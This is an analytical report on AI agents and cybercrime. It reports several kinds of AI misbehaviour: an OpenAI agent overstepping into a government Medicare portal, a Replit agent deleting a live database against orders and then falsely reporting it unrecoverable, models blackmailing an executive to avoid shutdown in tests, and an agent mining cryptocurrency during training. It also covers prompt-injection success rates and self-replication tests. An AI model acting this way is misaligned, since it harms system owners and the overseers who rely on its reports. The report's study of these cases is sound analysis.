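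PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, found OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in both timing and method. It also found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious attacks but did not enable officials to recognise an incident like this one. Officials were unsure whether the incident was new, so nobody considered the wider consequences early on.

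Human intruders are often found sooner because many of them announce themselves. In the break-ins that the security company Mandiant investigated in 2024, the median intruder had been inside for 11 days before the victim knew. The median was five days when the attacker told the victim, usually with a ransom note, and 26 days when another outsider did. An overstepping agent has no reason to send a ransom note, and it takes no money that anyone would miss. Services Australia learned of the intrusion from OpenAI, even though it has a security centre that operates day and night.

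On the other hand, an agent's developer may be able to reconstruct everything the agent did, which the police can rarely do with a human intruder. OpenAI could have done this in June but didn't until August. Ax Sharma, a security researcher quoted by Coker, concluded that if one of the richest AI companies can't see what its own agent is doing to other people's systems as it happens, an ordinary business should assume that it can't either, unless it has special monitoring.

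The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised publicly at the end of September and announced an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, after chief executive Sam Altman declined to appear. Kwon called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated". He promised that the company would notify victims immediately, even if it had only partial information, monitor models more closely during training, and search its tests back to November 2025 for other breaches.

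Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same inquiry in Sydney that his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites and would have reported any within days. PM&C notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have since revealed comparable incidents outside Australia, and it expects more.

### Was it a crime?

If a person had done what the agent did, the police would probably have had a simple case. Albanese said in September that he was seeking urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. By 10 November it was clear that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), he didn't answer directly when asked whether this was because the company had not technically broken the law.

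The most likely obstacle to prosecution is intent. Australia's Criminal Code makes unauthorised access to restricted data a crime, with up to two years in prison, but only if a person means to cause the access and knows that it is unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have met either condition in June. A company can also be guilty if its culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, but prosecutors would have had to show this about a research team that apparently did not know what its agent was doing.

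Courts have dealt with accidental damage by hackers. In 1988 Robert Morris, an American graduate student, released a program meant to spread quietly between computers, but it spread far faster than he had planned and disabled thousands of them. Morris argued that he had not intended any damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended to get into the computers without permission. OpenAI has a better defence than Morris, since it seems to have intended neither the damage nor the access.

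To close this gap, the Australian review asks officials to consider a new "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose AI model does something harmful, if the company did not take reasonable steps to stop it. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Australia already has an offence of this type for companies whose employees or agents bribe foreign officials, and Britain has one for fraud. For these offences, prosecutors don't have to prove that the directors knew about the bribery or fraud.

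The main argument in court would be over what counts as a reasonable step. Companies have decades of experience preventing bribery with training, audits and approval rules. AI developers have much less experience to draw on, and PM&C itself expects advanced systems to keep behaving in ways that are hard to predict, monitor and control. OpenAI could say that nobody foresaw this particular intrusion. A prosecutor could reply that running a model with reduced safeguards on the open internet, without watching where it went, was unreasonable whatever it ended up doing. The prosecutor's argument seems stronger to a layman, and it will get stronger with each incident that companies disclose.

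A new offence could also discourage disclosure, because a company that risks prosecution over what it finds has a reason not to look very hard. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in its own records, and the agency might never have known if OpenAI had kept quiet. To encourage disclosure, the review recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines, along with protection for developers who come forward. The protection would be modelled on Australia's existing limits on how its cyber agencies can use what victims of an attack tell them. But stronger protection would also leave companies with less to fear from the new offence if they report.

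The government accepted all 18 recommendations and plans to introduce legislation in 2027. The legislation would create a regulator able to impose large penalties on companies that fail to report incidents quickly or refuse independent checks of their models. The AI researcher Toby Walsh doubts that fines can be large enough to matter to such wealthy companies, and wants the people who run them to be criminally liable. Albanese would not say directly whether the June incident would have breached the planned laws.

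Civil liability does not require criminal intent. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$812 because its website chatbot had misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. An expert quoted in Scimex (2026) on the July intrusion took the same view of agents, warning that "The AI went rogue" must not become a way of shifting responsibility from the institutions behind them. But a civil claim usually requires a loss, and the intrusion into the Medicare portal caused little beyond the cost of investigation and repair. It therefore counts as "access documented".

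### Agents with the customer's password

Unlike the agent in the Medicare case, which had to break in, an agent that holds a family's bank password can lose the family's money without doing so.

Many of the unvetted agents that American banks reported in October 2026 appear to have had such access. No bank has publicly confirmed that a customer lost money this way, and if a customer did, it would be hard to establish what had happened. OpenAI could compare its agent's instructions with what the agent did, but a bank would have to get the instructions from the customer or the company that sold the agent, which may not want to share them.

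American law may not entitle these customers to a refund from their bank. Under the federal rules on electronic payments, known as Regulation E, a bank must generally refund a transfer that its customer didn't authorise. There is an exception for transfers made by someone the customer gave the means of access to, unless the customer has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. The exception was plainly written for a friend or relative with a borrowed bank card. If an agent counts as such a person, a family whose agent sends $900 to the wrong plumber will have to recover the money from the plumber or from the agent's maker.

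The family has a better case if an outsider hijacked its agent, since the thief never had anyone's permission. The bank can still argue that the family chose to give its password to software that strangers could manipulate. Ordinary bank fraud is simpler, because a thief who steals a password can't claim the customer lent it to him.

A website's owner may also sue over an agent that does exactly what its user wants. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser agent shopped in customers' Amazon accounts. Amazon relied partly on America's main anti-hacking law, the one Morris broke. The following March a federal judge in California issued a provisional order in Amazon's favor, finding that Comet had the customers' permission but probably not Amazon's. An appeals court then put the order on hold.

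### An agent that deleted a company's data

In July 2025 an agent from the programming company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. Lemkin was using the agent to build an app and had told it to make no more changes without his permission. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,100 companies. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but he got it back. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate customers' live databases from the copies its agents work on.

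Engineers make the same mistake. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which stores programmers' code, deleted the wrong database while trying to fix a fault. Several of the company's backup methods had not been working, and it permanently lost about six hours of customers' changes. This accident did more lasting damage than the agent's. There are no good figures on how often agents and engineers destroy data for the same amount of work, so it isn't clear whether using agents makes such accidents more common.

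The false report worries me less than a permanent deletion would have, but it is the less familiar problem. GitLab's engineer realised within seconds what he had done and told his colleagues. A customer who believed Replit's agent might have given up on data that was still recoverable. Nobody should rely on an agent's own account of an accident, and a company can prevent this kind of accident by denying its agent access to the live database and its backups.

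### Hijacked agents

A criminal does direct a hijacked agent, but the agent belongs to someone else, who usually doesn't know it has been hijacked. Security researchers have reported many weaknesses that allow this, but far fewer losses. The table lists four well-known cases from 2025.

| Case | What happened | Known loss |
|---|---|---|
| AIXBT, an agent that posted about cryptocurrency and had its own funds | An outsider gained control and had it send cryptocurrency away | About $106,000 |
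| Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant | Researchers found that an outsider could have made it leak a company's data, and Microsoft fixed the weakness | None |
| Amazon Q, a programming assistant | An outsider got instructions to delete users' data into a published version | None, according to Amazon |
| Nx, a widely used programming tool | Thieves used the AI agents on programmers' computers to help look for passwords and keys | More than 2,000 credentials |

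AIXBT is the clearest loss, and the agent itself sent the money. But it is a borderline example because the outsider had broken into the system that its operators used to control it, and a thief who takes over the controls of any payment program can make it send money. In the Nx case, the thieves also collected passwords by ordinary means, and the public count doesn't separate what the agents found. Planted instructions therefore have the grade "access documented", since there is good evidence that agents helped but poor evidence of how much.

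Tests suggest that the low losses don't come from strong defences alone. In January 2025 staff at NIST published attacks on an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated workplaces. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the best new one they developed succeeded 81% of the time. When they repeated each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

Planted commands work much less often against newer models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that they succeeded about 1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 in a web browser, even when the attacker could adapt, but it still called this a meaningful risk. If that rate held outside the laboratory, an outsider whose message reached 10,000 such agents would hijack about a hundred of them. A month later OpenAI wrote that the problem, like scams against people, would probably never be fully solved.

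A hijacked agent resembles an employee deceived by a scam, because both have legitimate access and act as if a false order were genuine. A firm's 500 employees differ in temperament and experience, and they sometimes talk to each other. If the firm replaces them with 500 copies of one agent, a message that works on one copy will probably work on many of the others. However, the developer can correct all the copies at once, which an employer cannot do with staff.

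Intent is easy to establish when someone has planted a message to misdirect an agent, because that person is an ordinary criminal. Finding the person who planted it is no easier than finding any other criminal, and the agent's owner may be the first suspect. When an agent sends a company's customer list to a stranger, the logs show an authorised program using an authorised login. Investigators have to find the planted text among everything the agent read that day, and those records may not have been kept.

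### Agents that steal for themselves

No public case shows an agent stealing money or data to serve a goal that no person had given it. In the nearest case, described in *Let It Flow* (2025), researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba were training an agent called ROME, which at some point began using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, though no task called for it. The company's security systems detected the activity, and staff at first suspected an ordinary fault or intruder.

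Mining cryptocurrency on someone else's computers without permission is a common crime among people. ROME, however, used the machines of the company that was training it, and the researchers regarded the mining as a side effect of the training. Before calling this theft by a self-directed agent, we would want some sign that the agent meant to keep or spend the proceeds. An agent that has learned to try all sorts of commands may start mining without any particular purpose.

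Anthropic tested for more purposeful harm in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). It had 16 models from several developers handle email at a fictional company. In one version, the emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and most of the other models did so often.

The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, and an agent in a real office would rarely encounter both a threat and a secret at the same time. The models may also have treated the story as fiction. But Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it stated that it thought the situation was real, compared with 7% of those where it stated that it was in a test. These models are now old, but the experiment shows that a model can choose a crime to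 protect itself without anyone suggesting one, so self-directed blackmail is rated "shown in tests". Self-directed theft is still rated "argued only".

The argument for expecting agents to steal long predates modern agents. Money and computing power will help an agent pursue whatever goal it has, so agents with very different goals could all have a reason to steal. Sceptics answer that today's agents mostly work on one task at a time and stop when it ends, so they have little use for savings. That is true of most agents now, but companies are selling agents that run for longer and remember more.

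Unlike a human thief, an agent stealing for itself would also need computers to run on that its developer couldn't switch off, and a way to pay for them. AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) tested the necessary skills separately. Models at the time could often rent computing power and copy simple programs to new machines, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up lasting copies of themselves.

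The most thorough recent outside review concerns a much larger danger, catastrophic harm from misaligned models. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of such harm as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would have stopped them. METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also doubted that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked.

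A judgement that the risk is low because agents have limited capabilities must be reassessed for each more capable model. It is also less reassuring about small thefts than about catastrophes. Agents have already emptied copies of flawed smart contracts in tests, and the OpenAI agent got into a government server while doing something else. Some agents can probably steal a few thousand dollars in cryptocurrency today, so if none has done so for itself, the most likely reason is that few are inclined to.

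An agent may already have done such harm on its own without anyone recognising it, because the victim would see an ordinary theft and look for a human thief. A developer searching its own records, as OpenAI did in August, has the best chance of finding the first case. But when an open-weight model runs on a private computer, its developer has no records to search.

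## What keeps a break-in from becoming a loss, and does it hold against agents?

A thief who gets into a bank account still has to move the money somewhere the bank can't recover it, then spend it without getting caught. Most of the obstacles to doing this work equally well whether a person or an AI agent broke in. They are much weaker when the money moves instantly or in cryptocurrency, and they don't stop intruders who want something other than money.

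### Fraud checks and payment holds

Banks check payments for fraud and stop or delay suspicious ones. British banks prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, according to News in the Channel's *Security Experts Warn Rising Risk of AI-Powered Voice Fraud*. In unauthorised fraud, the thief makes the payment rather than persuading the customer to make it. FF News reported that banks stopped 70p of every pound that thieves tried to take this way in the first half of the year. A thief whose payment fails may try again, so these figures could include some of the same money more than once.

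Agents could make small thefts more worthwhile, though they don't make a large payment to a stranger look less suspicious. The consumer group Which? reports that the value of unauthorised fraud fell by 5% in 2025 while the number of cases rose by 11%, so the average theft shrank by about 14%. Which? suggests that thieves may be taking smaller sums to avoid the banks' checks. Nobody has linked this to agents, but cheaper labour would also encourage smaller thefts.

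Delaying a payment gives a bank time to have a person review it. Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, completes transfers within seconds, and the sender's bank can't reverse them. Banks may therefore hold a suspicious payment for up to 30 minutes by day and 60 at night (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026, *PixSim*). If nobody reviews the payment in time, it goes through. In the paper's simulation of Pix, matching analysts' shifts to the hours when alerts arrived cut the share of alerts that expired before review from 52% to 2%, without adding working hours. A bank that faced many more attempts from agents would need either more reviewers or better automatic checks.

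### Getting a payment back

When victims report fraudulent transfers quickly, the FBI asks banks to freeze the money. In 2025 it did this in 3,900 cases, and $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved was frozen, or 58%. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* gives a rate of 61% for transfers within the United States, which implies about 52% for those sent abroad.

A freeze can also protect later victims. In April 2025 a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. The FBI had gotten that account frozen the month before in a different case, so the receiving bank questioned the payment and the city's bank recalled it.

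These rates overstate overall success because the FBI uses the process only for cases that meet its criteria. The money it froze was about 3% of all losses reported to it that year. Brazil's figures, which cover every claim that banks accepted as fraud, are much worse. Zeimarani and colleagues report that the central bank's recovery scheme returned only 9% of the money in 2025, and that 82% was lost because the receiving accounts no longer held enough.

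Thieves empty those accounts quickly. In one Brazilian case, they moved 863,000 reais (roughly $160,000) from five victims through four layers of accounts in under five hours. *Following the Fraud* (Westmore and Owen, 2025), a study for the defence think tank RUSI, found a similar pattern in Britain. It analysed £7.2 million that left known criminal accounts at Lloyds Bank in summer 2024. About 28% of the money that came in left within 15 minutes and another 25% within the hour, and less than 15% was still there after a day. Lloyds paid for the study, and other banks may differ.

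Human thieves can already move stolen money within a few minutes. Agents would gain little by doing it faster, because victims often take hours or days to notice a theft.

### Why thieves need money mules

The accounts that receive stolen money mostly belong to money mules, people who pass it on for the thief. Some take a cut. Others answer a job advertisement or do a favour for someone they met online, and a few never learn what their account was used for, according to *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (2026).

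*Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, by the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley (2011), argues that the supply of mules limits bank theft more than the supply of stolen passwords does. The argument starts from Regulation E, the American rule that makes banks refund transfers a customer didn't authorise. If anyone with the password could send money from an account irreversibly and without a trace, a dishonest customer could send her savings to a secret account of her own, blame a thief and collect a refund. Banks could not afford refunds on those terms. So if a transfer needs only a password, the bank must be able to reverse it or find out who received the money.

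The thief can get around this problem by using a mule. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and sends $8,100 to the thief through a service such as Western Union, which doesn't reverse transfers. When the victim complains, the bank refunds her and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The thief still has the $8,100, which has in effect been stolen from the mule. If the mule can't pay, a bank bears the loss.

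The prices of stolen logins support this argument. Criminals offered the logins to accounts holding $10 million for $500. Even if a login cost 5% of the balance, which Florêncio and Herley consider a generous estimate, the person who emptied the account would keep the other 95%. Few thieves would sell at these prices if they could easily take the money themselves. These are asking prices, though, and nobody had publicly documented a completed sale.

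Passwords also far outnumbered mules. One network of hijacked computers was collecting banking passwords at a rate of 303,000 a year, while most mules handled a single transfer. In an earlier paper, *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010), Florêncio and Herley called mule recruitment the bottleneck in online fraud. We Fight Fraud, a British anti-fraud firm, quotes their conclusion that a small fall in stolen logins would not reduce fraud at all.

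Banks often reversed the first transfer. Florêncio and Herley list five thefts from American organisations, reported by the journalist Brian Krebs, in which thieves sent out about $5 million and banks blocked or recovered $4 million of it. These cases made the news, so they may not be typical.

The argument covers only US consumer accounts and needs some adjustment elsewhere. In Brazil, a Pix transfer is final from the start, so a thief doesn't need a mule to make it irreversible. He still needs an account in somebody else's name, because the police could trace money sent to his own.

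### What cheaper attempts are worth

An example with invented figures shows what a shortage of mules would mean for agents. Suppose a gang tries to break into bank accounts. Its expected profit per attempt is

pkV − c

where p is the chance of success, V is the sum taken, k is the share the gang keeps after paying mules and other helpers, and c is the cost of an attempt. The gang breaks even when V = c/(pk).

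Suppose p is 1% and k is 50%. If a skilled person makes each attempt and it costs $50, the gang needs to take at least $10,000 from each account it gets into. If an agent makes the attempt for $1, $200 is enough. Far more people have $200 in the bank than $10,000, so the agent greatly increases the number of possible victims.

Now suppose the gang's mules can handle only 100 thefts a month and each theft takes $2,000, of which the gang keeps $1,000.

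| Attempts a month, at $1 each | Accounts the gang gets into | Thefts its mules can handle | Gang's share | Profit after the cost of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 100 | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| 40,000 | 400 | 100 | $100,000 | $60,000 |

The gang would do best to stop at 10,000 attempts, which is just enough to keep its money mules busy. Going from 20,000 attempts to 40,000 costs it another $20,000 and adds nothing to the sum stolen.

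The example assumes every account yields the same amount, but real accounts differ. A gang that could get into 400 accounts would empty the 100 richest. Extra break-ins can therefore increase losses even when the number of mules is fixed, but only up to the amount each mule can move before a bank notices.

### Are mules still scarce?

Later researchers mostly agree that cashing out is hard to scale up. *Organized Financial Cybercrime* (2020) describes spending illegal money safely as a major bottleneck. In *Combating Organized Platform Abuse*, He and Loh (2026) argue that a gang cannot operate at large scale and low cost while spreading its money across many receiving accounts. Fake customer accounts get cheaper as a gang makes more of them, but each mule has to be recruited separately, and each new bank or merchant account has to pass its own identity check. To save money, gangs reuse a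 few receiving accounts, which makes the gangs easier to catch.

He and Loh work on fraud at Grab, a Southeast Asian ride-hailing company, and tested the idea on two real frauds there. In one, criminals abused the company's discounts. A warning sign was right only 16% of the time for individual customers, but more than 91% of the time once He and Loh looked for merchants where it was unusually common. This is good evidence that the criminals shared a small number of receiving accounts, although discount abuse is a different crime from emptying bank accounts.

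But mules have become much more numerous than Florêncio and Herley thought likely. They doubted that criminals could recruit the third of a million mules a year needed to use one network's stolen passwords. An Indian government registry has since sent banks the details of more than two million accounts that received money directly from fraud victims, according to *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem*. That total has built up over time, but it covers only accounts the authorities know about.

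British cases are rising too. Cifas, a fraud prevention body, recorded more than 13,000 cases linked to mules in the first half of 2026, 69% more than a year earlier, according to AML Intelligence. Part of the increase was a rebound from a 17% fall the year before, reported in Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat*. The two changes imply a rise of about 40% in two years. Banks may also have become better at finding mules or more willing to report them.

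*Money mules as a service* (Robertson) reports that specialist groups now recruit, check and manage mules for other criminals. If a gang can hire more mules whenever it needs them, it makes more sense to treat mules as an expense than as a fixed limit on thefts. The gang in the invented example could get past 100 thefts a month by paying more for mules, which would lower k. Bank theft would still be much harder to expand than break-ins, because the cost of a mule doesn't fall when AI gets cheaper.

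Agents could also help recruit mules, since recruiting is mostly persuading people through messages, and agents have kept up convincing friendships in tests. The evidence that agents could help recruit mules is "argued only". A mule still has to be a real person with a bank account, and most mules can't use that account for long once the bank becomes suspicious.

Banks are also using AI to find money mules. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a model in live use that raised the "yield rate" of alerts from 61% under the old rules to 89%. Yield rate usually means the share of alerts worth pursuing, so it doesn't measure how many mules the model missed.

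### Identity checks

Banks and exchanges ask for proof of identity before they open an account. When Florêncio and Herley wrote their paper, this generally meant visiting an American bank branch. Many banks now open accounts online, so an agent can try to open one.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a Russian-speaking criminal had automated sign-ups at exchanges and marketplaces, passed identity checks, and kept the verified accounts for later use. The case shows that automation can get past identity checks, but Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts failed, so we can't tell how often it works. Anthropic also doesn't say whether anyone used the accounts to move stolen money.

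British evidence is mixed. Invezz's *AI-driven fraud surge puts UK mobile banking and online accounts at risk* (2026) reports that Cifas members recorded 444,000 fraud cases of all kinds in 2025, the most ever, and that AI has made it easier to get past verification. But FICO's *UK Demonstrates Resilience in the Face of Relentless Social Engineering Tactics* reports that losses to identity fraud fell by 12% to £54 million that year. FICO, which sells fraud detection software, credits better prevention for the fall. If AI had made identity checks useless, these losses would probably have risen.

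Checks at account opening can't stop most mules, because a mule can pass them honestly. About 60% of the mule accounts in Westmore and Owen's data were more than a year old, and about 20% were more than five years old. According to *Mule risk moving inwards*, a UK Finance guest article, banks miss 75% of future mules at the application stage and take eight months on average to catch mules among their existing customers.

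Identity checks matter more against an agent that steals for itself. It has no passport and no legal right to an account, so it would have to deceive a bank, find a human helper or keep its money in cryptocurrency.

### Extortion and cryptocurrency

An extortionist doesn't need a money mule if the victim pays in cryptocurrency, because the victim sends the money directly and no bank can recall it. A thief who steals cryptocurrency doesn't need one either. Cryptocurrency systems can allow irreversible transfers because nobody has promised owners a refund. If a bank promised refunds on irreversible transfers, false claims would ruin it.

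Without the limit of 100 thefts a month, the invented gang would make $180,000 from 20,000 attempts and $360,000 from 40,000. Cheap agents are therefore most useful to criminals who can already collect their money without a bank.

These criminals face other limits. Extortionists need victims to pay, and most victims of data theft now refuse. Cryptocurrency thieves eventually have to exchange what they stole for something they can spend, often at a business that checks identities. He and Loh expect their argument to be weaker where such businesses have lax controls. Someone who steals a small amount also has an easier time than the people who robbed Bybit, because few investigators will spend months tracing $2,000.

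None of this restrains an intruder who doesn't want money. A spy who copies tax records doesn't need a money mule, and neither does an activist who publishes a party's membership list. Florêncio and Herley saw criminals' interest in money as good news, because banks have had centuries of practice against theft and getting away with money is much harder than "simply smashing things up".

### The decisions people keep

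In the cases Anthropic reported in September 2026, people mostly chose the targets, reviewed the results and handled the money themselves, even when agents did nearly all the work in between. A person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins reported, so more autonomy didn't necessarily mean more harm.

The finding shows how criminals currently use agents, which may differ from what agents could do if their owners trusted them. In the 2025 extortion campaign, the criminal let Claude decide which data to take and how much to demand. An extortionist can safely delegate those decisions because he can read the ransom note before it goes out. Letting an agent control the proceeds is riskier, because one wrong payment could lose all the money.

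Human approval doesn't slow agents down much. Even at ten minutes per review, the upper end in the 2025 espionage campaign, one person could approve 240 attacks in a 40-hour week. A gang that needed mules would probably run out of them long before approval time became a limit.

### Arrest

The prospect of prison deters people because they have something to lose, but an AI agent can't go to prison and has no family or savings. Developers train commercial models to refuse criminal requests, but those refusals don't depend on how likely the police are to catch anyone.

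The owner of a directed agent can still go to prison, so the threat of arrest deters him somewhat. It does less to prevent harm from overstepping agents, whose users and developers may not have intended a crime. In those cases the law can only give the company a reason to be more careful.

Even for human criminals, the risk of arrest is often low. Westmore and Owen cite an estimate by Britain's National Crime Agency that more than 75% of reported fraud takes place at least partly overseas. Most of the suspected overseas attacks on South Korean financial companies remain unsolved. Cooperation between countries can make arrests more likely. The FBI's work with Indian authorities led to about 175 arrests in 2025, including those of six people in a network that had cost American victims more than $48.7 million.

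Agents could make such cases harder to solve by reducing the number of people a gang needs. A criminal who works alone with agents, instead of running a call centre with 100 workers, has no accomplices who might talk to the police. But agents produce detailed records of everything their owner asked for. Investigators have already found such records on several criminals' exposed servers.

Mules are the easiest people to find because they use accounts in their own names. Outseer's *Money Mule Accounts* quotes a director of the trade body UK Finance as saying that few mules are convicted and that criminals had tricked or coerced many of them. The threat of prison can't deter a mule who doesn't know he is committing a crime.

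### Account bans

An AI company can cut off a criminal without knowing his name or location. One Anthropic study draws on 832 accounts it banned for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic used what it learned to improve its misuse detection. The study is good evidence that the company finds some criminals, but the number of bans doesn't show how many of them stopped committing crimes.

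Anthropic's September report shows that some banned users came back quickly. An operator who provided access to Claude for scientists in countries Anthropic doesn't serve returned within days. Anthropic also banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, which it accused of copying Claude's abilities, but the activity soon moved to a second set of accounts. The French-speaking activist who attacked political parties ran his campaign for a month on other customers' stolen access keys, so banning an account in his own name would not have stopped him.

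These are unusually determined users, and a large company can replace 5,000 accounts more easily than a petty thief can. The cases also leave out anyone who gave up after a ban, because Anthropic would have nothing more to report about them. Others may have switched to another company's model, where Anthropic can't see them. To judge whether bans work, outsiders would need to know what share of banned criminals return, how long they take to return, and what they do in the meantime.

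Bans probably work best against people with little money or patience. In the invented example, they raise c, the cost of an attempt, because the criminal has to buy new accounts or learn to use another model. If c rose from $1 to $2, the gang would need to take $400 instead of $200 from each account to break even. This would protect some of the smallest accounts but make little difference to a gang that takes $2,000 at a time. AI companies can raise the cost further by sharing what they know about banned users, as Anthropic says it does, so that a criminal can't just open an account with a competitor. But he could still download an open-weight model, which no company can take away.

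## How much has AI added to cybercrime so far?

Nobody has a reliable figure. Up to the end of 2025, AI probably saved criminals a lot of work without adding much to their victims' losses. The campaigns of 2026 look more serious, but hardly anyone has published the losses they caused.

The only official count comes from the FBI. In 2025 it received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. These accounted for about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses.

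### The FBI's count

The FBI had not published a count of AI-related complaints before. The count includes any complaint that "contained references to" AI, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, so it covers cloned voices, faked videos and emails written by chatbots. It would presumably also include complaints about fake investments in AI companies, even if the criminals had used no AI. The count doesn't show how many of the crimes involved agents.

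The average loss in these complaints was about $39,900, almost twice the average for all complaints. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the $893 million in losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Investment fraud causes large losses with or without AI, so the higher average doesn't mean that AI doubles what a fraudster can take. Complaints that mention AI make up about 7% of losses to investment fraud and 2% of other losses.

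The FBI's count almost certainly understates how often criminals use AI, because most victims can't tell. The FBI warns that AI-made content is "becoming increasingly difficult to detect", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. The count could be missing a lot of AI use in Southeast Asia's scam compounds, where Gressel and colleagues found ChatGPT in daily use. According to the FBI, groups in that region run most cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost victims $7.2 billion in 2025. If even half of those losses involved AI at some point, they would be four times the FBI's figure for AI-related losses from all crimes.

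But the workers in those compounds mostly used AI to translate and polish their messages, and many of the victims would have lost their savings even if the scammers hadn't used AI. So the $893 million figure can understate the losses from crimes that involved AI and still overstate the losses that AI added. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the figure "a floor, not a ceiling", which is right only for the losses from crimes that involved AI.

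The $893 million is also small compared with the recent growth in reported cybercrime losses, which rose by about $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025. Even if AI had caused all the losses in these complaints, and there had been no such losses the year before, that would explain only about a fifth of the rise. Unnoticed uses of AI could explain more, but so could many other things, such as cryptocurrency prices or victims' willingness to report.

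### What banned users did with Claude

An AI company can see what its users asked for, so it doesn't have to rely on victims noticing that AI was used. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It compared each user's actions with the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and recorded 13,873 matches.

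Most of the users wanted help preparing an attack. About two thirds had Claude work on malware, while only 54 of the 832 used it to move from one machine to another inside a network they had broken into. Four fifths of all the users worked with an agent, Claude Code.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up the threat the user posed, how much Claude contributed, and the damage that resulted or could have resulted. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

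That is a large increase, but it is hard to say what it measures. Because the score is a sum, someone who builds working malware can score highly even if there is no evidence that they used it. Guru and colleagues say that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. They also acknowledge that the increase may simply reflect Anthropic getting better at detecting dangerous users.

Changes in what users asked for are more informative, though modest. Requests for malware and other preparation became 12% less common in the second half of the year. Requests for help finding accounts inside a victim's network became 9% more common, and requests for automated copying of data became 6% more common. This fits a shift from preparing attacks to carrying them out.

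The number of attackers using AI is probably growing, as Guru and colleagues conclude, but their sample can't show this because they chose accounts with enough detail to analyse. They also had no comparable group of attackers who worked without AI, so the study can't show how much harm Claude added.

Verizon, the American telecoms company, used much of the same data in its annual report on data breaches, published in May 2026. The report's section on AI, produced with Anthropic, covered 793 attackers, according to Security Boulevard's *The AI Governance Gap*. Anthropic later added a month of data for its own study. The two reports agree largely because they describe many of the same people, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence.

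Verizon found that AI was mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect", according to Devdiscourse's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says*. Verizon added that this might already be out of date. Its report uses data from 2025, before Claude Mythos Preview and other models that are much better at exploiting software flaws.

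### How 31% of breaches became AI's work

Verizon's best-known finding shows how easily people attribute crimes to AI. In 31% of the breaches it studied, the intruder got in by exploiting a software flaw. For the first time in the report's 19 years, this was more common than using a stolen password.

That figure covers all exploitation of flaws, whether or not the attacker used AI. But the headlines of Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* and ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) give it as the share of breaches in which AI helped. Since Verizon examined more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, the headlines imply that AI helped in almost 7,000 of them. Verizon invited this mistake in its own press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), which describes the breaches in that figure as starting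 with exploitation "in an AI world".

AI may well have contributed to the rise. But criminals exploited flaws on a large scale long before they had AI, and a longer list of known flaws or slower security updates could produce the same trend.

### Google's reports through 2026

Google sees a wider range of attacks than most AI companies. It runs the Gemini models and also owns Mandiant, a security company that investigates break-ins, including those in which criminals used AI other than Gemini. Its reports from 2026 describe a rapid change.

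Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, reported that attackers in the last quarter of 2025 were using AI to speed up research, phishing and malware development. Google had not seen state-backed hackers or propagandists achieve any "breakthrough capabilities". Criminals were interested in AI agents, and Google had seen agent tools advertised, but it had no evidence yet that criminals were using them. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*, Google still had not widely seen mass attacks run entirely by agents in late April.

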